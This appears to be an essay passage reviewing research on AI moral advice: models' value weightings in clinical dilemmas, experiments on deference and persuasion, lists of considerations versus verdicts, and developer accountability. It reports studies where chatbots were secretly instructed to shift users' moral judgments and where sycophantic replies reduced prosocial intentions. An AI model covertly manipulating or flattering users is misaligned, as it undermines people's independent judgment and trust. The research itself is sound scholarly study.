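Here p is the share of answers that favour the first recommendation, and logit p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Each Δ records how much better the first recommendation serves one value than the second does, on a scale from −2 to 2. The calculation solves for the weights w. Kaleido's decision rule starts with weights and adds up to a verdict. This method does nearly the reverse, working out which weights would have produced the verdicts. Unlike relevance scores, these weights reflect how much a value counts when somebody has to choose. A last step converts them into shares that add up to 100%.

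| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Individual physicians' autonomy shares ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%. Chandak and colleagues measured each model's overall distance from the pooled profile, and eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did. Two models can therefore mention the same four values in their explanations and still rank them in opposite ways, which a reader couldn't tell from the list alone.

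The exact shares are less reliable than the broad picture. They depend on judging which values each recommendation promotes or violates, and when eight physicians repeated that step without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels. With the new labels, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same order of values, and 6 kept the same top value. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The method also assumes that a value has the same weight in every case, which few physicians would accept.

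Chandak and colleagues found that rewording the dilemmas had little effect on three models they tested. The models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they saw the identical text again. Reversing a value-laden detail, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, raised the rate to 23%. The team takes this as evidence that the models respond to values and not to surface wording, which seems right. However, about three out of four answers stayed the same after the reversal. That may be reasonable where other values decided the case, but a model that mentions a patient's wishes may not act on them.

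Chandak and colleagues put the dilemmas to the 12 models in January 2026, and several newer generations have followed. In July the team repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was even more consistent than GPT-5.2, giving near-identical answers in 46 of the 50 cases, up from 40. Its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six cases, so a patient in one of those cases would have received different advice after a software update.

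Chandak and colleagues suggest that clinicians could consult several models with different priorities. The models' value profiles differ from one another about as much as the physicians' do, which is enough for this to work. But someone would have to decide which models to include and how much each vote counts, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that these are value judgments too. Showing the clinician every recommendation, with its reasons and how many models made it, would remove the need to weight the votes. It would also keep the disagreement visible, whereas merging the recommendations into one would hide it again.

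## Checking what happens when people use the output as advice

Talat and colleagues argued that a moral verdict is prescriptive regardless of what its developers intended, while the Delphi team relied on disclaimers. How far the objection holds depends on how users react to the output, which neither side had measured in 2022. Researchers have since run many experiments on moral advice from AI, but nearly all of them use advice that takes one side, so the results apply more to Delphi's format than to Kaleido's.

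### Advice with and without an argument

*Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) provides the most direct test, in a pre-registered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants read the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would kill him but stop a runaway trolley and save five people. They then received advice before judging what was right. The researchers varied whether the advice favoured or opposed the sacrifice, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

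The table gives the share of people who judged the sacrifice right after reading advice from ChatGPT.

| | Advice in favour | Advice against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT's argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Advice changed people's judgments a lot, and adding an argument did not make it more effective. Bare advice had a slightly larger effect, but the 11-point gap is probably noise. With about 160 people in each of the eight groups, chance alone moves it by about seven points either way. The figures do rule out a large benefit from the argument. The pattern was the same when the advice came from "a moral advisor", so it isn't specific to chatbots. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice may simply offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

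This seems encouraging for models that generate considerations. If the recommendation influences people much more than the reasons do, a list of considerations without a recommendation should steer them much less. But the experiment can't establish that, because every argument in it took one side and so already contained a recommendation, and no participant read reasons for both options. The footbridge dilemma is also unusual because few people have a settled view of it and following the advice has no consequences for them.

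### Deferring to advice or weighing it

Philosophers who write about moral advice distinguish between people who defer, changing their minds because the adviser seems to know better, and people who weigh reasons, changing their minds because the adviser's points convince them. Deferring to a physicist about states of matter is sensible, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor thinks so. A common objection is that deference leaves people with a conclusion they don't understand and can't apply to the next case.

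Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested which of the two happens with AI, using everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for keeping the promise and four for taking the money.

In the first study, 189 people in Britain read such advice on six dilemmas. Half thought it came from ChatGPT and half from a philosopher with a PhD. The direction of the advice moved judgments by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The supposed source made no significant difference to this effect, although people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

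The second study let 490 people try the adviser first. Half used a chatbot instructed to be useful, and half used one instructed to seem useful without being useful. The latter's advice on lazy teammates included daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants, and participants rated it far lower. Yet when it then gave sensible advice on the laptop or a used car, it influenced them as much as the useful chatbot did.

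In the third study, the chatbot gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons, and absurd reasons may have weakened the recommendation's effect. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer one answer at a time, on the rule that "this advice seems good enough".

That conclusion is worrying, but the result has another possible explanation. Everyone who hears about the laptop already knows the reasons on both sides, a promise to a relative and an extra $100. A bare recommendation may prompt people to recall and weigh these reasons, in which case spelling them out would add nothing. The experiment can't distinguish this from deference. If people are recalling the reasons themselves, a list of considerations for an everyday case would also mostly name things its readers already know, and would be useful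 mainly in unfamiliar cases.

Other studies confirm that it matters little whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation with four studies, found no meaningful overall difference in how much AI and human advisers influenced people. In everyday dilemmas, selfish advice multiplied the odds of a selfish choice by 1.65 when it came from an AI and by 1.46 when it came from a human. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same gap between trust and behaviour among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more but still tended to shift their judgments towards AI advice. This is evidence against relying on disclaimers like the Delphi team's, because users who know that an answer comes from a machine, and trust it less for that reason, may follow it anyway.

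### When explanations do matter

One experiment found that explanations made AI answers much more influential. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 2026) adapted a 1950s test in which people hear a group give wrong answers before giving their own. The 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas. On 12 of them, the answers they heard first went against what a control group had thought right. One group heard these answers from six actors on a video call, another from a supposed AI, and a third from the same AI with a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

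The researchers measured how far people's answers were from the scripted ones, so a lower number means more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the bare AI answers, 1.23 for the explained ones and 1.12 for the human group. The explained AI answers therefore influenced people almost as much as a group of six people did.

Participants spoke their answer aloud and also entered one privately on a form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's explanations. People seem to have gone along with the humans to avoid embarrassment. In interviews, some who heard the AI's answers without explanations dismissed the system as a "soulless machine" or thought it needed more training, while some who heard the explanations credited it with knowledge of moral norms.

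Venerina and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the two studies in which reasons added nothing, but the set-ups differ. Their scripted answers contradicted common opinion, and a strange answer without a reason looks like a mistake. In the footbridge and laptop cases, both options were already respectable. A short justification may therefore matter most when it makes an otherwise unacceptable option look reasonable. If so, lists of considerations raise the same concern, since a model that invents a reason for a bad action makes the action look somewhat more respectable.

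The evidence is thin, though. Each group had about 40 people, too few to show that explained AI answers and human pressure influence people equally. A hidden assistant played recordings in place of a real AI. It is also unclear which way the scripted answers leaned, because the paper describes them as based on moral rules, yet one sample explanation favours an option because it "preserves more lives". The explanations also always defended a single answer.

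### Two weeks after the conversation

A verdict that changes how a person judges later cases is more serious than one that changes a single decision. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, looked for lasting effects among 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, it had secret instructions to push their rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

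| Aim of the conversation | People | Rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| A stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed and stayed there. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the chatty one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence. The researchers write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

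The design makes some of this hard to interpret. Even without persuasion, people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one the next time, and unusually low ratings tend to rise. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the same directions. The control ratings look stable partly because they average near the middle of the scale, where rises and falls cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. But the control chats never touched on the moral question, so the study can't show whether a balanced five-minute discussion of the manager would also have moved people. "Moral values" is also too broad a term for ratings of the same eight acts.

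Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, test more directly how a developer's choice of principles affects users. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from overall outcomes (utilitarianism). In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then made their own judgments. Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in leaning towards rules and 0.98 in leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later, with no further contact with the chatbots, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

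A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Participants also rated 11 new policies, among them legal assisted dying and mandatory vaccination, which the chatbots had not been built to discuss. Lyu and colleagues found that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and that this leaning was associated with lower support for nearly all the policies. The evidence for an effect on policy views is weaker than the evidence for the shift towards rules, because it rests on a statistical model that treats the leaning as the cause of those views. The outcome-based chatbot had no such indirect effect on policy views.

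Neither study tested a list, but Lyu and colleagues' result is relevant to lists that lean one way over many uses. Someone who asks about a white lie and reads one list heavy on duties will hardly change, but after a hundred such lists they might start to see situations in terms of duties. This is speculation, since both of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots defended a theory in live conversation, but it is a reason to pay attention to what a model regularly omits, even when each list looks reasonable.

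### The missing comparison

The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users judgment more than people think* reports that, after the first of their ChatGPT experiments, Krügel and colleagues proposed that chatbots should either decline to give moral advice or give balanced answers that describe all possible attitudes. They acknowledged that developers can train a chatbot to handle the trolley problem, but that everyday moral questions are subtler and a chatbot may fail to recognise one. Russo and colleagues also favour presenting several perspectives, which they call "essential" for thoughtful decisions in cases where people disagree.

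No published experiment appears to have given some people a verdict and others a two-sided list for the same dilemma and compared their judgments. The claim that lists prescribe less than verdicts therefore rests on argument and a few related experiments.

The closest design is Wolff's third study, in which participants saw advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, people mostly followed them. When they conflicted, people decided based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and neither adviser had an inherent advantage. This suggests that conflicting advice gets people to consider its substance, which is also the purpose of a list of considerations. But each adviser still recommended an option, so participants were choosing between two verdicts.

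*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varied an adviser's verdict and its reasons separately. The 121 participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. For each of eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, they then read three AI replies based on their answers. The first recommended the option their values favoured and gave reasons that fit those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons that didn't fit, and the third gave reasons that fit but recommended the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time.

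People seem to want advice that starts from what they care about, and many don't need it to confirm their choice. A list that names the reader's values and shows where they conflict might give them that. The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks: 12% wanted no adviser for consultation, and 38% wanted none acting on their behalf. However, Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, so a participant might have preferred the other one all along. Here too, every adviser argued confidently for one option.

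To a reader who has already decided, part of any two-sided list will read as a counterargument. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) had 130 people in Japan judge two trolley dilemmas and then read ChatGPT's case against their own judgment. About 32% reversed their view in one dilemma and 37% in the other. Those who had been unsure or had found the judgment difficult were more likely to switch, while general trust in AI made no difference. The study had no group that reconsidered without reading a counterargument, so some of these reversals may be ordinary wavering. Still, counterarguments can evidently change people's judgments, so a list that includes them can influence its readers.

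Users may also prefer one-sided answers. In a vignette experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), replies that affirmed the user's conduct raised people's belief that they were right by 2.04 points on the rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45. People also rated these replies as better and were more inclined to use the AI again. Someone who has told the white lie and wants reassurance may be happier with "it's okay" than with a list of considerations that includes honesty. A company that trains its models on user ratings would have a reason to drop the list.

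The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Some participants would judge a dilemma with no advice, some with a verdict, some with a verdict and an argument, and some with a list of considerations on both sides. If the list doesn't prescribe, the average judgment in its group should stay close to that of the group without advice, and people in the two groups should disagree among themselves about equally. The researchers would also need to vary the list. For a dilemma about lying, one version could have five items against the lie and two for it, and another could have the reverse. If judgments shifted toward the side with more items, the list would be steering people without giving a verdict. Asking participants afterwards to explain their decision to someone else would help show whether they had weighed the reasons or merely counted them.

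### What a reader can dispute

Talat and colleagues objected that a verdict comes without reasons people could argue with. A list of considerations clearly improves on this. For the lie to a friend, Kaleido makes at least three kinds of claim that a reader can reject: that honesty is relevant, that it opposes the lie, and that the explanation connecting the two is sound. The friend might reply that honesty requires a true answer only to a sincere question, and that nobody who asks about a speech at midnight is sincerely asking for a review. The label "it's okay" would give no reasons for this moral argument to address.

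However, readers still can't see much of the information they would need. Kaleido discards most of its hundred candidates, and an ordinary user doesn't see which ones or why. The list doesn't show how many people hold each view or how strongly. Nothing marks a missing consideration, so readers have to notice the gap themselves.

The explanations also give readers less to argue with than they seem to. Sorensen and colleagues define Kaleido's explanation task as generating "a post-hoc rationale", a reason produced after the fact. The relevance score and the valence don't depend on it, so if a reader completely refuted the explanation for honesty, honesty would keep the same scores and the same place on the list.

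People also give reasons after the fact, and a rationale can be a good argument whatever produced it, so its origin matters little to a reader who only wants to think the case through. It matters more to someone who wants to correct the system or challenge a decision that relied on it, because refuting a rationale produced after the fact does not change the verdict. Kaleido's decision rule does let users act on an objection by setting an item's weight to zero. A general chatbot can revise its list when a user objects, which is closer to a debate, but it may only be agreeing with the user. Neither the zero weight nor the revised list shows whether the objection was good.

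### Can a list be neutral?

The argument for calling a list neutral is that readers can weigh its contents but have no conclusion to defer to. Landes and colleagues add that when people judge reasons for themselves, the adviser's character doesn't matter, because a good point is still good when it comes from someone they distrust. They accept the view that language models have no commitment to truth, and argue that this makes it inappropriate to defer to them but does no harm to a reader who evaluates the reasons. On this view, a list could even help people grow morally by showing them a consideration they had missed.

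The argument against is that a person or process has to choose the items. One of Kaleido's published outputs concerns "gambling with my boss". Six of its eight items oppose the action: professionalism, loyalty, financial well-being, the right to a safe and professional workplace, the duty to keep a professional relationship with one's boss, and the duty to uphold company policies. Personal enjoyment supports it, and autonomy could go either way. The list contains no verdict, but almost every reader would infer one. Some items also depend on facts missing from the input. The company may have no policy on gambling, and the two may not be playing for money.

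Deciding when a second side deserves a place is itself a moral judgment, so a longer or more balanced list would not remove the problem. Even to check for false balance, Sorensen and colleagues first had to decide which actions no reasonable person would defend. Listing the majority's reasons for discriminating against Roma people presents those reasons as respectable. Leaving them out seems right, but it is not neutral, because it favors the minority's side.

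*Limitations of Computational Morality*, a conceptual paper on improving human morality with AI, raises a further difficulty.

A cancer-detection system has one purpose, so its developers can test whether it is safe. It is much less clear how to test the safety of a chatbot that may serve the same person as adviser, therapist and partner. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, it is also still unclear how a moral adviser could work without influencing people in ways they don't notice. This problem applies to lists of considerations as well as verdicts, because readers can evaluate the reasons they are shown but not how the system selected them.

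A list of considerations is therefore not neutral, but it does differ from a verdict. A reader can disagree with one item and keep the rest, and can reach either conclusion without contradicting the output. The experiments on deference give some reason to expect that this difference matters, because bare recommendations were enough to influence people. The missing experiment would show how much the choice of items still influences readers.

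### Who answers for a list

Talat and colleagues objected that nobody is accountable for a model's judgment. Responsibility is spread across more people with Kaleido than with Delphi, and none of the people who supplied or checked Kaleido's training data have seen the new lists it generates. Sorensen and colleagues restrict the dataset and model to research, release them on individual request, and do not endorse uses such as policing speech or promoting particular values. They also argue that open access allows the scientific review that accountability needs. Review can show how an error arose, but it doesn't give the person affected anyone to complain to.

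A list of considerations makes an individual user's responsibility clearer. If the friend reads the list and then praises the speech, the decision belongs to the friend, who can't pass it off as the model's verdict. That is fair between friends, but it works less well when an organisation uses the list, because a manager can point to the considerations on the screen while the supplier points out that the software made no recommendation. This way of assigning responsibility also assumes that the reader weighed the considerations, and the evidence on deference casts doubt on that.

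Developers of general chatbots have gone further than the Delphi and Kaleido teams in one respect by publishing rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, from January 2026, asks for balanced information on questions where reasonable people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion. By default, Claude should not volunteer its own opinion on such questions. The constitution also rejects false balance, so this reticence doesn't extend to every claim that somebody disputes. It does take a side on honesty, since Claude itself should not tell even the white lies that many people consider harmless.

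OpenAI's Model Spec plays the same role for OpenAI's models. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asked the assistant to describe significant views fairly, with detail in proportion to their support. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and within OpenAI's limits the models should serve what people value. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. For moral questions, this puts the user's values at the centre, which fits the idea of giving users a list of considerations to weigh. It also leaves the model to judge whether someone asking about a white lie wants reasons or reassurance.

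These documents meet part of the accountability objection. They identify the company that chose the policy, and a critic can quote a rule, show that it is mistaken and demand a change, which nobody could do with the patterns in Delphi's parameters. The documents also make clear that the developer decides which principles a model follows, a question Lyu and colleagues raise. That may not satisfy people who think the public should have a say.

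The rest of the objection still holds. A published rule records what a company intends, but its models may not follow it. In the clinical study by Chandak and colleagues, models named the values on both sides and still recommended the same option almost every time. The rules are also written for disputes like abortion, while most moral questions resemble the wedding speech, where a model may not recognize that there is anything to balance. No rule settles whether the sister's feelings belong on the list. She and her brother have to live with the result, but neither can appeal against advice that a chatbot gave to somebody else.
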